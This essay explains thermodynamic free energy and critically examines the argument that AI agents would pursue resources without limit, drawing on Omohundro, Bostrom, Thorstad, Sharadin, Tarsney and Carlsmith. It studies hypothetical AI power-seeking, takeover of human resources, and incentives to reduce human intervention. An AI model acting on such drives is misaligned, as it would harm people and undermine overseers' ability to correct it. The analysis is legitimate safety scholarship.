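# From needing some free energy to wanting unlimited free energy: a step in arguments about AI and resources

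## What is free energy, and why would an AI agent seek it?

Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work, such as turning a motor, lifting a weight or running a computer. The term comes from thermodynamics, the physics of heat and work. It appears in arguments about catastrophic risk from advanced artificial intelligence because an AI agent (a system that chooses actions to bring about some goal) uses free energy in almost everything it does. Starting from this need, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that capable agents with nearly any goal will try to acquire more resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom went further in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), arguing that for a very wide range of goals, agents would try to acquire resources without limit.

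### Energy that can do work

If a battery powers a lamp in a closed, well-insulated room until the battery is flat, the room loses no energy. The battery's chemical energy becomes light and heat, the walls absorb the light, and the air and furniture end up very slightly warmer. But the energy is no longer useful, because nobody can run the lamp again on that warmth.

Entropy increases when the energy in a battery spreads through a room as heat. Entropy is roughly a measure of how many ways a system's particles could be arranged while the system looks the same from outside. The energy allows vastly more arrangements when it is shared among all the molecules in the room than when it is stored in the battery's chemicals. By the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system does not fall, so the warm room will not recharge the battery by itself. Recharging it requires free energy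 from outside the room.

A short formula ties these quantities together:

F = U − TS

Here F is the free energy and U is the internal energy, which is all the energy the system contains, both in joules. T is the absolute temperature, measured in kelvins from absolute zero (a warm room is at about 300), and S is the entropy, in joules per kelvin. At a fixed temperature, the most work a change in the system can produce equals the drop in F.

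Suppose the battery gave up 9,000 joules and T stayed at 300 kelvins. U didn't change, because no energy left the room. Heat raises entropy by the amount of heat divided by the temperature, so S rose by 9,000 / 300 = 30 joules per kelvin (leaving aside small changes in the battery's own chemicals). TS therefore rose by 9,000 joules, and F fell by 9,000 joules, which is the work the battery could have done and no longer can.

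Chemists now call this quantity the Helmholtz energy. IUPAC's *Helmholtz energy (function), A*, an entry in the official glossary of the international chemists' union, has the same definition and lists free energy as the older name. Chemists normally use a related quantity, the Gibbs energy, for processes at constant pressure, such as a battery running on a table. The difference between the two does not matter for arguments about AI. The "free energy" in Karl Friston's theory of the brain is a statistical quantity and a separate subject.

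Negentropy is the gap between a system's entropy and the highest entropy it could have. If nothing else in the room could burn or run down, the room reaches its maximum entropy once the battery is flat and the heat has spread evenly, so its negentropy at the start was 30 joules per kelvin. Multiplying that by the temperature gives the 9,000 joules of free energy, which is why people in these debates use "negentropy" and "free energy" almost interchangeably. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger, who popularized "negative entropy" in his 1944 book *What Is Life?*, wrote in a note that for physicists he would have talked about free energy instead.

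Free energy runs out, although energy itself does not. Once one agent has used a joule of free energy, no other agent can use it.

### Goals, means and expected utility

A final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is one it pursues because doing so helps it achieve something else. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates the difference with air travel. People on a plane bought tickets because they wanted to get somewhere, and it would be silly to infer that they all enjoy buying tickets.

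Bostrom holds that more or less any final goal could go with more or less any level of intelligence. For example, a very intelligent agent might want to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, or to calculate decimals of pi forever. If this is right, knowing that an agent is very intelligent tells us almost nothing about its final goals. Its behaviour may still be partly predictable, because means vary less than final goals do. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means. Bostrom names five: staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, thinking better, having better technology, and acquiring resources. He claims that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these, but allows for exceptions.

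Omohundro had earlier called such tendencies "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests an urge like those people feel. He points out that most people file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

Both writers mostly have in mind an agent that maximises expected utility. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes that fit the agent's goals better. To find the expected utility of an act, multiply the utility of each outcome by the probability that the act leads to it, and add up the results:

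expected utility of act a = Σ P(outcome | a) × utility(outcome)

A maximiser picks the act with the highest expected utility. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, describes a chess robot whose utility function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot can spend the night playing, for ten certain wins, or trying to get a second processor, with an even chance of thirty wins and an even chance of none. The first option has an expected utility of 10. The second has 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0 = 15, so the robot goes after the processor, although its designers gave it no goal about processors.

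*Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2007), from a talk given in September 2007, argues that even an AI that starts out as a neural network or a theorem prover has grounds to become an expected-utility maximiser, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. An agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will keep driving between them, using up time and fuel without ever being better off by its own standards. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself has a reason to remove every flaw of this sort. Omohundro appeals to a theorem, in the tradition of John von Neumann's work on rational choice, by which an agent with no such flaws behaves as an expected-utility maximiser. Bostrom is less convinced by a related argument about incoherent beliefs, since an agent that never expects to meet anyone clever enough to exploit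 the incoherence loses little by it and may save itself some effort.

In economics, the marginal value of a resource is what one more unit of it adds to expected utility. Omohundro explains this with the design of a body. A bigger heart pumps better and bigger lungs breathe better, but the two compete for space in the chest. The designer should shift space to whichever organ would do more good with it, until a little extra space would do equal good in either. The marginal value of free energy is what the next joule would add to the agent's expected utility, given the joules it already has. That value may be high for the first joules and very low for later ones.

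### Three claims about free energy

The argument that leads from physics to an agent with an unlimited appetite contains three claims:

- The need claim: every goal that requires changing the physical world uses some free energy.
- The more-is-better claim: whatever amount of free energy an agent has, a further amount would serve its goals at least slightly better.
- The unlimited-pursuit claim: an agent will go on acquiring free energy for as long as it can reach any.

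Omohundro makes the first two claims together. The passage that Arbital quotes from the 2008 conference paper *The Basic AI Drives* begins with the need claim, that nobody can compute anything or act on the physical world without using "space, time, matter, and free energy". The next sentence is the more-is-better claim, or close to it: "Almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources." The 2007 talk makes both claims in the same order and explains free energy as energy in a form that can do useful work. Omohundro is slightly more careful in the 2013 restatement, writing that "most goals" need physical and computational resources and that better outcomes "can usually be achieved as more resources become available".

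The claim that an AI agent needs some free energy applies to thinking as well as building, because a computer is a physical machine. Physicists are still studying what physical resources computation uses. In *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, Reilly and Lloyd (2025) count time, energy, entropy and free energy as the resources that computational work requires, and apply their measures to ordinary electronics, living things and black holes.

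Bostrom largely takes the need claim for granted (resources, he writes, "facilitate physical construction projects") and focuses on the other two. He notes that people usually want far more than their bodies need, and that much of the excess goes towards status, mates, friends and influence. But he calls it "entirely unwarranted" to conclude that a superintelligence, a mind far beyond any human one, would want only modest resources if it had no social world to compete in, perhaps enough computing power to run itself and a virtual reality. Given mature technology, he argues, "time, space, and matter, and other forms of free energy" could serve almost any goal. (Time is not actually a form of free energy, though matter can store it.) An agent could turn such resources into living things, extra computing speed, a longer running time, simulated civilisations, backup systems or perimeter defences.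 Projects like these, he adds, could easily use up more than one planet.

In Arbital's more precise version of the more-is-better claim, a goal gives an agent reason to acquire every joule in reach if, for each plan the agent might adopt, another plan uses one more joule and has a higher expected utility. The stock example is a paperclip maximiser, an agent whose only final goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. It is supposed to meet this condition because, for any plan that makes paperclips, some plan with more energy makes more of them. Arbital also includes agents that make diamonds or build happy civilisations in this class.

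Bostrom concludes that an extremely wide range of final goals "would generate the instrumental goal of unlimited resource acquisition" in a singleton, his word for an agent with no serious rivals that can settle world policy alone. Such an agent would send out self-copying probes, and its infrastructure would fill a growing sphere around its home planet until the accelerating expansion of the universe put everything else out of reach. Two further points are meant to extend the conclusion to agents with modest goals: acquiring resources gets easier as technology matures, and even an agent that only had to make 32 paperclips could use more resources to check its count. Bostrom also names agents to which the conclusion may not apply. Those without an easy way to expand may find it not worth the effort, and a latecomer may find that its competitors have already taken everything.

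Omohundro's 2007 talk comes close to saying that AI systems would want unlimited resources, though he does not use the word "unlimited". He grants that designers could try to give AI systems goals with built-in limits on resource use, but says the systems are "always going to feel the pressure, if they can, to increase their resources". Since most resources are in space, this pressure would push the systems to look beyond Earth. His example is a machine built to play chess that "wants to build a spaceship".

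### Why the third claim matters for people

Human beings also live on free energy. Food is stored sunlight, and so, less directly, are coal and oil. The need claim alone is little cause for alarm, because it is also true of a bakery or a hospital. An agent that needed only a certain amount could buy its electricity as a factory does and leave the rest for everyone else. An agent that fits the unlimited-pursuit claim would not choose to leave any. It will sooner or later want the sunlight that falls on farmland and the matter in cities and human bodies. Bostrom writes in a footnote that human beings might be threats to such an agent, and that "they certainly constitute physical resources".

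None of this requires the agent to be hostile. In Arbital's entry, the paperclip maximiser does not hate anyone but has a use for what people are made of. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, makes the same point about AI systems in general, which "do not particularly a priori care about who you hurt" when they gather resources. The 2013 version lists "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder" as ways such a system might get what others own. An agent might keep to trade if it were weaker than its neighbours or gained more from their help than from their property. Bostrom warns that such good conduct lasts only as long as it benefits the agent. He writes that the behaviour of an agent that calculates pi "would instantly take a sinister turn" once it expected more decimals from destroying the human species than from cooperating with it.

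## What is missing between needing some free energy and wanting ever more?

Even if every goal needs some free energy, it does not follow that more would be better whatever amount an agent already has. Every soup needs some water, but adding more water does not always make a soup better. Needing some free energy implies only that each goal has a minimum, which leaves open whether more would be better above that minimum.

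Some later summaries include only the stronger of the two claims. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the case for resource acquisition in one sentence: "With more resources, the agent will be better at achieving the end goals." Most of the exceptions it mentions come from game theory, where other agents may react to what an agent wants. *Institutional AI* (2026) says that convergent goals, including resource acquisition, appear in advanced systems "regardless of final objectives". Neither sentence specifies how much an agent would want or what it would give up to get it.

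### The premises

The full argument has five premises:

1. The need claim: every goal that requires changing the physical world uses some free energy.
2. The more-is-better claim: whatever amount an agent has, more would raise the chance that it reaches its goal, or the degree to which it does.
3. The cost premise: at every amount, the gain from more energy exceeds the cost of getting it.
4. The maximiser premise: the agent maximises expected utility.
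5. The no-conflict premise: no other goal of the agent forbids the taking or outweighs the gain.

Conclusion: the agent will go on acquiring free energy for as long as it can reach any.

Someone who doubted the need claim but accepted the other four premises would still have to accept the conclusion. Physics explains why the argument is about free energy rather than gold or postage stamps, but not how much of it an agent will want.

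Strictly speaking, the more-is-better claim is also redundant, because a gain that exceeds a cost must be greater than zero. It is still worth stating separately because a person can accept it and reject the cost premise. For example, most people could use another thousand dollars, but most of them turn down overtime at some point. "Cost" here includes the energy and time the agent spends, the risks it takes, and the alternatives it gives up.

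The maximiser premise excludes satisficers, which accept any option above a set standard. A satisficer might agree that another joule would help a little and still not seek it. The no-conflict premise matters because an agent may have several goals, and some of them may work as prohibitions that no gain elsewhere can outweigh.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) questions both of these. It observes that convergence scenarios tend to treat an agent as "a unitary optimizer" with one overriding goal, whereas a language model learns from texts that express many human goals and values, and picks its answers partly at random from plausible continuations of a conversation. The point about many goals is a good argument against the no-conflict premise, but the point about randomness is weaker, because a system can choose its words partly by chance and still pursue one goal steadily over thousands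 of steps.

### Where an agent stops

Let V(E) be the expected utility an agent gets from having an amount E of free energy, and C(E) the cost of acquiring that amount, in the same units. A maximiser wants V(E) − C(E) to be as large as possible. It therefore goes on acquiring while the next unit adds more value than cost, and stops where the two are equal:

V′(E) = C′(E)

V′ is the marginal value of energy and C′ its marginal cost. The cost premise amounts to claiming that V′(E) is greater than C′(E) at every amount of energy E the agent can reach, so it never arrives at a stopping point. Whether that is true depends on the shape of V, and three shapes cover most cases in this debate.

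A goal may require only a certain amount of free energy, with any more adding nothing. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, gives the example of buying a stick of gum at the corner store, for which one dollar is as good as a million. An agent with such a goal stops once it has enough energy if getting more would mean giving up anything at all. If getting more would mean giving up nothing, the agent is indifferent, and we can't predict from its goal what it will do.

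If the curve of energy's value to the agent flattens, more is always better, but each unit helps less than the one before, so the agent stops when the next unit is no longer worth what it must give up to get it. If the curve is a straight line, as for the paperclip maximiser, each unit adds as much as the last. The agent then takes everything it can reach, provided that it always gives up the same amount for each unit and that this is less than the unit is worth. It may still stop if it has to give up more for each further unit, for instance if the nearest energy is easy to take and the rest belongs to well-armed neighbours.

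The table uses invented numbers to show how much the shape matters. It lists how many units an agent acquires before it stops, at one price and then at a price ten thousand times lower.

| What each further unit adds to expected utility | Units acquired at a cost of 0.01 each | Units acquired at a cost of 0.000001 each |
|---|---|---|
| Step: the first unit adds 1, the rest add nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Flattening fast: 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125, and so on | 6 | 19 |
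| Flattening slowly: 1, then 1/2, then 1/3, and so on | about 100 | about 1,000,000 |
| Straight line: every unit adds 0.1 | all within reach | all within reach |

Even if we know that more energy is always better for an agent, we know almost nothing about how much it will take. In both flattening cases, more is better at every amount, but when energy becomes ten thousand times cheaper, one agent barely responds and the other wants ten thousand times as much.

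Bostrom does consider the effort and resources that acquisition takes, and his case for unlimited acquisition rests largely on these falling. He argues that self-copying probes might make expansion worthwhile even if the extra resources had only slight value. He adds that even a superintelligence that cared only about what happens on its home planet could use distant resources to compute better ways of running the planet and to build stronger defences. He thinks this "might well continue indefinitely" despite steeply declining returns.

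That is possible, but each further unit is also worth less to the agent, so the outcome depends on whether its value falls faster than the effort and risk of acquiring it. For the fast-flattening agent in the table, that effort and risk would have to at least halve with every unit acquired. Bostrom estimates neither rate. Self-copying probes are the best case for him, since the launching agent does almost nothing to produce the later copies. Some risk may remain, because a copy might malfunction or become a rival. In a footnote on technology, Bostrom allows that an agent unsure of its own stability might hold back from developing things that could threaten it.

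In a further footnote, Bostrom considers whether an agent that cares less about the distant future would eventually lose interest in expansion, since it can reach new matter no faster than light allows. He replies that discounting shrinks the present value of a probe launched in a hundred million years, but also shrinks the present value of the resources needed to launch it by the same factor, so the comparison hardly changes. This removes one reason for stopping but doesn't show that the probe was worth launching to begin with.

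### Useful, sought, and sought to the point of catastrophe

Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence passes from one claim to another within a sentence. Certain means would raise the chances of success for a wide range of goals, and this is supposed to imply that they are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the two and adds a third claim, which he thinks the argument for catastrophe actually needs:

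- Goal Realization: there are several things that would increase the chances of an agent realising its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue these things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

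Thorstad uses money as an example. He has no doubt that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Getting away with it removes the risk of prison, so he refrains because robbery conflicts with his other goals, not because he fears being caught.

The example also shows the gap between pursuing something and pursuing it to excess. Thorstad very much hopes for a monthly salary. Far fewer people would rob a bank for money than hope for a salary, and hardly anyone seeks control of the whole world. He thinks this is partly because they would fail and partly because most people find the prospect unappealing.

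A defender will answer that people have scruples because of how they evolved and grew up, and a machine may have none. Thorstad accepts that some AI agents will have goals their makers did not intend, but such a goal could be as minor as caring slightly too much about green tea. The argument works only if agents have far worse faults, and Thorstad describes two. An agent might give human disempowerment much less negative weight than it should. Or, in what he calls "rapid swamping", it might weigh disempowerment properly but value another goal so highly that an achievable amount of success at that goal would outweigh disempowerment.

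Whether the value of more energy can outweigh an agent's dislike of harming people depends on the shape of the value curve. Suppose an agent counts the ruin of humanity as a loss of 1,000. If value rises in a straight line, with each unit of energy adding 0.1, the gain exceeds that loss after 10,000 units. If the curve flattens so quickly that the gains never total more than 1, the loss always outweighs them. An agent with a modest dislike of harming people and a satiable goal could therefore be safer than one with a much stronger dislike and an open-ended goal.

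Thorstad offers a test of his own as evidence that language models weigh competing goals. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and explained why doing so would be wrong. This shows that the model could recognise a conflict between goals even though the instruction didn't mention one. But an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what a model would do as an agent with access to real resources.

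Catastrophic Goal Pursuit does not require an agent to want unlimited free energy. An agent that wanted only the sunlight falling on Earth would stop at a definite amount, but if it took all of that sunlight, everyone would starve. So showing that most agents would stop somewhere refutes the claim that they would pursue free energy without limit, but it doesn't show that they would stop before causing a catastrophe.

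### What it means for energy to promote a goal

Like Thorstad, Sharadin thinks Bostrom's argument moves too quickly, but places the fault earlier, in the idea that acquiring resources "promotes" a goal. Sharadin reconstructs the argument from two premises: an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals, and acquiring extreme amounts of physical resources promotes almost any goal. It follows that almost any superintelligent agent has a reason to acquire extreme amounts. This seems obvious for energy, because an agent with more than it needs can trade the surplus for whatever it does need.

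On the most natural account, an act promotes a goal if it makes success more likely. More likely than what, though? Suppose the comparison is with doing nothing. Then doing nothing can never promote a goal, and that is wrong: a job applicant who will get the post unless he pesters the department promotes his goal best by sitting still. Sharadin goes through two other fixed baselines, finds counterexamples to both, and concludes that promotion is always a comparison between one act and another. The claim about resources then splits in two:

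- Acquiring extreme amounts rather than none at all promotes almost any goal. Sharadin finds this very plausible but harmless, because agents will rarely face that choice. A guaranteed basic income would be enough to spare them from it.
- Acquiring extreme amounts rather than moderate amounts promotes almost any goal. This would be alarming, but Sharadin says it is false. The gum buyer gains nothing from a fortune, and someone whose goal is to be middle-class would be defeated by one.

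Sharadin illustrates the trick with a man called Brett. Almost whatever Brett wants, he is more likely to get it if he cooks and eats people than if he cooks and eats poison. That is no reason to avoid Brett unless those are likely to be his only two options.

On another account of promotion, an act promotes a goal if it makes the world match the goal more closely. A world in which an agent has counted 99% of the sand on a beach is closer to a full count than one in which it has counted half. Building a bigger power station does not by itself bring the count closer to completion. This helps Sharadin less than it may seem, since buying a train ticket doesn't bring anyone closer to Paris either, yet it is a sensible step towards getting there. As Sharadin notes, supporters of this account usually combine it with the one about probability, and then we again have to compare extreme amounts of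 free energy with moderate ones.

The harder cases are open-ended goals such as calculating the digits of pi, for which more energy always seems better. Sharadin replies that Bostrom has given no reason to think most goals are like this, and that having resources differs from pursuing them. Sharadin would happily have many millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them. Trying for an extreme amount is harder than trying for a moderate one, and it can go wrong in worse ways. This objection to the cost premise applies even to the paperclip maximiser.

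A maximiser compares taking more with its best alternative, so the answer again depends on marginal value and marginal cost. Sharadin's examples show that the more-is-better claim fails for some ordinary goals, but not how common such goals will be among AI agents. A defender of the claim could also reply that the gum buyer might lose the dollar on the way to the shop, so a second dollar is worth something. Whether that reply works depends on how much risk remains and whether so small a benefit could ever justify its cost.

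Clark (2026) has conceded this last point while defending a closely related argument, which concerns people's power to override an AI agent rather than energy. In *The Veto Variable*, he argues that for almost any goal an agent regards as settled, the possibility of human intervention lowers the expected success, which gives the agent some reason to make intervention less likely. Replying to criticism from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, Clark accepts that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction".

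Clark adds that hardware failure and competing agents also lower the expected success of almost any goal, and that the loss from human intervention could be negligible. If people rarely have good cause to intervene against a well-behaved agent, the incentive to avoid intervention "exists in sign and vanishes in force". He also says that the argument assumes maximisation, so a satisficer might never consider the matter. The same points apply to free energy. If one more joule raises the chance of success by one part in a trillion, the claim that more is better holds, but nobody can predict what the agent will do without knowing what it must give up to get the joule.

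### The defenders' reply

Defenders can say that they never meant the need claim to be enough on its own, and the texts partly support them. Omohundro described tendencies that might be counteracted. Bostrom wrote of a wide range of goals and situations, not all of them. He also attached two conditions to his example of the agent with 32 paperclips to make: gathering more resources must have no relevant cost to the agent, and no other action may have a higher expected utility. These are close to the cost premise and the maximiser premise. Defenders are then claiming that the extra premises hold for the agents worth worrying about, namely very powerful ones.

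In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) makes part of this reply precise. He describes an agent's situation by the set of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and the agent can bring about whichever one it favours with a probability of at most 80%. More of an all-purpose resource, such as money, energy or computing power, might raise that limit to 85% for each outcome. If the new set extends beyond the old one in every direction like this, the agent can always take its best old option and shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. So every expected-utility maximiser that is not indifferent between all outcomes prefers having the extra resource, and will accept some loss or risk to get it.

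This result needs almost no assumptions about what the agent wants, but it does require that the agent's control over outcomes be incomplete. An agent that can already guarantee the outcome it wants has nothing to gain, so the theorem does not apply to the gum buyer who already has a dollar and is sure to keep it. The theorem also shows only that the agent will give up something, not how much. Tarsney calls the link from his theorem to actual resources "a bit more tenuous" than some other applications, because supposing that a resource helps with every possible end takes a good deal of idealisation. Most real choices that open some options also close others.

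He thinks the result is most informative about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Most maximisers would find such power tempting, unless their prospects without it were already very good or trying to get it would require giving up a great deal. He says the result may be relatively uninformative in a world of many competing powers.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose formulation of the argument from power-seeking Thorstad criticises, reaches a similar position in the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He admits that he left instrumental convergence "too amorphous" in some earlier work. To judge whether an AI agent with some incentive to seize power would try to, one has to compare its best plan for doing so with its best alternative. That comparison depends on how likely the plan is to succeed, how bad failure would be, what the agent would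 have to do along the way, and how satisfied it would be if it left things alone. It also depends on how much time the agent has, since an agent with ten minutes to finish a piece of code may have no use for a plan to hack into more computers, even if more computing power would help in principle.

Carlsmith argues that most of these questions stop mattering for an agent that could take over the world very easily and by many different routes. Such an agent need not worry much about failure, and if it dislikes one route, it can probably find another that its scruples permit. Even a slight benefit is then enough reason to take over. In terms of the five premises, the cost premise becomes hardly stronger than the more-is-better claim, and the no-conflict premise becomes much easier to satisfy.

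The reply works best for an agent that can already take nearly everything with almost no effort or risk. Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible, but far from obvious, that such an agent could appear if AI abilities grew very fast. Weaker AI systems would already have changed the world by then, and some of them would be guarding against the new one. An agent that still had to gain power gradually would face real effort and risk at each step, and might have reason to stop on the way. Carlsmith is less hopeful about avoiding a broader danger, in which people keep control only because many AI agents either choose not to seize power or fail when they try.

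Each premise calls for its own evidence:

| Premise | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| The need claim | The physical limits on computing and building, and the energy that particular tasks use |
| The more-is-better claim | Whether some finite amount can fulfil a goal, and how much further energy reduces the remaining risk of failure |
| The cost premise | The price and danger of acquiring energy, compared with using leverage to get the same result from energy that others spend |
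| The maximiser premise | What the theorems on power-seeking assume about agents (Thorstad doubts that the best-known one supports the conclusion), and whether AI agents in experiments stop when they have enough |
| The no-conflict premise | What AI agents do when taking more would break an instruction or harm someone |

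## How much free energy does a goal need?

The need claim doesn't specify how much free energy a goal needs. The amount depends on what has to change, how soon the agent wants the result, and how long it wants the result to last. The smallest amounts come from the physics of computing.

### The least energy a computer can use

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least heat that a computer must give off when it erases a bit, the unit of information that is either 0 or 1. Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1, and the computer resets it to 0. Before the reset the cell could be in either of two states, and afterwards it can be in only one, so its entropy falls by k ln 2. (Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.69.) By the second law, the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much, which at temperature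 T takes heat of at least

E = kT ln 2

for each erased bit. At 300 kelvins this comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule could erase some 350 billion billion bits. Experimenters confirmed the principle in 2012, as *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) reports.

Today's chips use far more energy than this. In *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026) calculate that switching one state-of-the-art transistor takes 30 to 50 attojoules (billionths of a billionth of a joule), more than 10,000 times Landauer's bound. A single multiplication involves thousands of such switches, and moving the data takes still more energy. A complete AI system therefore uses 10 to 100 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, billions of times Landauer's bound.

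Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026) estimate a much larger gap in *Photons = Tokens*. They put the energy a language model uses to produce a token (a word or part of one) at about 1.8 joules, which is about 5 × 10¹⁹ times their Landauer bound of 3.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per token. But that bound allows for only 12 erased bits, while the model carries out around a trillion operations to produce the token, so only a computer that erased almost nothing during those operations could come near it.

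Conventional chips cannot close most of either gap. They lose the energy stored in a transistor each time it switches, and a transistor needs roughly 100 kT per switch to work reliably. Charging the wires between transistors takes energy too. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that these chips can become at most about 200 times more efficient, with wide uncertainty.

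### Computing without erasing

Landauer's bound applies to erasing information, and a computer can calculate without erasing any. An AND gate takes two bits and returns 1 only if both are 1. When it returns 0, you can't tell from the output which of three possible inputs it had. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. Charles Bennett, Landauer's colleague at IBM, showed how to build whole calculations this way. The computer saves its intermediate results, copies the final answer into blank memory, and runs the calculation backwards, which returns the rest of the memory to its starting state.

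Given unlimited time and memory, such a computer could in principle bring its energy losses arbitrarily close to zero. Thumann and Soloveichik (2026), in *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing*, work out what it should do when both are limited. Suppose it has room for four saved states, a reversible move dissipates one unit of energy, and erasing a state dissipates eight. If it erases each old state as it goes, every step of the calculation dissipates 9 units. On the best schedule, it advances four steps at a time with nine reversible moves and one erasure, dissipating 17 units, or 4.25 per step. Avoiding erasure altogether soon takes a lot of energy, because each extra saved state doubles the length of calculation the computer can manage but nearly triples the number of moves.

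Reversible hardware is still far from the ideal. *RENESIS* (2026) presents a tool for designing circuits that recover their own energy, and notes that when such a circuit does erase information, it loses about as much energy as a switch takes, rather than Landauer's bound of kT ln 2. *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence* (Loss, 2026) proposes a gate made from the spins of single charges in a semiconductor. Loss calculates that the gate would use about 125 times Landauer's bound at 4 kelvins, and less than the bound with better components, but that version exists only in simulation.

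Cooling a computer to 4 kelvins in a room at 300 kelvins doesn't reduce the total energy needed to erase a bit. The erasure itself takes 1/75 as much energy at the lower temperature, but even a perfect refrigerator would use 74 joules of work to remove each joule of heat, which cancels the saving. An agent gains from cold only if its surroundings are cold too. Loss mentions orbit as one such place, since a machine there could radiate its heat into a sky at 2.7 kelvins.

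### From paperclips to the Sun

Making things takes far more energy than erasing bits, but ordinary projects still need very little compared with what is available. The table assumes that steel takes about 20 million joules per kilogram to make. The last column shows how long the sunlight reaching Earth, about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, takes to deliver the same energy.

| Use or source | Energy in joules | Same energy in sunlight reaching Earth |
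|---|---|---|
| Making 32 steel paperclips of one gram each | 6.4 × 10⁵ | 4 trillionths of a second |
| Training the AI model Grok 4 (final run) | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 7 thousandths of a second |
| A 1-gigawatt power station, for a year | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ | 0.2 seconds |
| All electricity generated in the United States in 2023 | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ | 1.5 minutes |
| The bodies of all living people (800 gigawatts), for a year | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | 2.5 minutes |
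| Sunlight reaching Earth, for a year | 5.4 × 10²⁴ | 1 year |
| The Sun's whole output (3.8 × 10²⁶ watts), for a year | 1.2 × 10³⁴ | 2.2 billion years |

The training figure comes from the research group Epoch AI, which estimates that training Grok 4 took 310 gigawatt-hours. It leaves out experiments and abandoned models, and Epoch AI finds that companies use many times as much computing on these as on the final run. The figure for human bodies counts only the energy people burn, about 100 watts each. Growing their food takes much more energy, because crops store only a small part of the sunlight that falls on them.

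An agent that only had to make the 32 paperclips would need about as much energy as an electric kettle uses in five minutes. If the unlimited-pursuit claim is right, the same agent would take the Sun's whole output if it could, which in one year is about 2 × 10²⁸ times as much energy. It would have to want the additional energy for extras such as the checking and defence that Bostrom describes.

People could also live on a tiny share of the Sun's output. Earth receives less than half a billionth of it, so a superintelligence that cared about people at all could keep them alive while giving up very little energy. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts the arithmetic but denies that it makes anyone safe. He compares asking a superintelligence for that sunlight to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault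 for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't pay unless he wants what the money would buy.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the size of the solar system protects us, but it assumes an agent that would lose something by leaving the sunlight alone. Yudkowsky expects such an agent because he thinks one with a complicated jumble of goals will probably have at least one goal that it can always serve a little better with "one more erg of energy" (an erg is a ten-millionth of a joule). That is a form of the more-is-better claim, and facts about how much energy goals need don't support it.

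### Goals with no minimum

The claim that a goal needs some free energy applies only to goals that require a change in the physical world. An agent whose only goal is never to send an email can achieve it by switching itself off.

Other goals do require a change, but one that happens without any help. Suppose an agent wants a cup of coffee to cool to room temperature. The coffee loses free energy as it cools, and the agent spends none. If it wants a pile of wood to burn, it needs a match, and the wood supplies the rest. In general, the least work an agent must supply to bring about a change at a fixed temperature equals the rise in the free energy F of whatever it is changing. If F falls, the agent need not supply any work beyond what it takes to start the process, and it might even come out ahead, for instance by using the fire to charge a battery. So the need claim is true of these goals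 only if we count free energy that was already in the coffee or the wood. (An agent may also be able to rely on energy that people and machines spend.)

There are also changes that leave F where it was. Moving a cart from one end of a level floor to the other is an example, since the agent can recover the energy of motion when it brakes. What it cannot recover is the energy lost to drag. If drag is proportional to speed, moving the cart a distance d in a time t loses

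E = cd²/t

where c measures the strength of the drag. Suppose d is 10 metres and c is 10 newton-seconds per metre. A trip of 10 seconds then loses 100 joules, and a trip of 1,000 seconds loses 1 joule. Every trip uses some energy, but a slower one always uses less. The need claim is therefore true of this goal, although there is no particular amount of energy that the goal needs.

In practice an agent usually has to keep itself running during the trip. If that takes P watts, the total energy becomes cd²/t + Pt, which does have a minimum. With P at 1 watt, the trip that uses the least energy takes about 32 seconds and uses about 63 joules. On any slower trip, the extra energy the agent uses to keep itself running is more than it saves on drag. A deadline also sets a minimum. If an agent without a deadline could trust a timer to wake it when the cart arrives, it might do better to switch itself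 off until then.

### Needs that end, continue or grow

Making paperclips takes a certain amount of energy once, while keeping something going uses energy at a steady rate, so the total grows in proportion to time. The human brain, for example, runs on about 20 watts, which *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) contrasts with the megawatt-hours used to train AI models.

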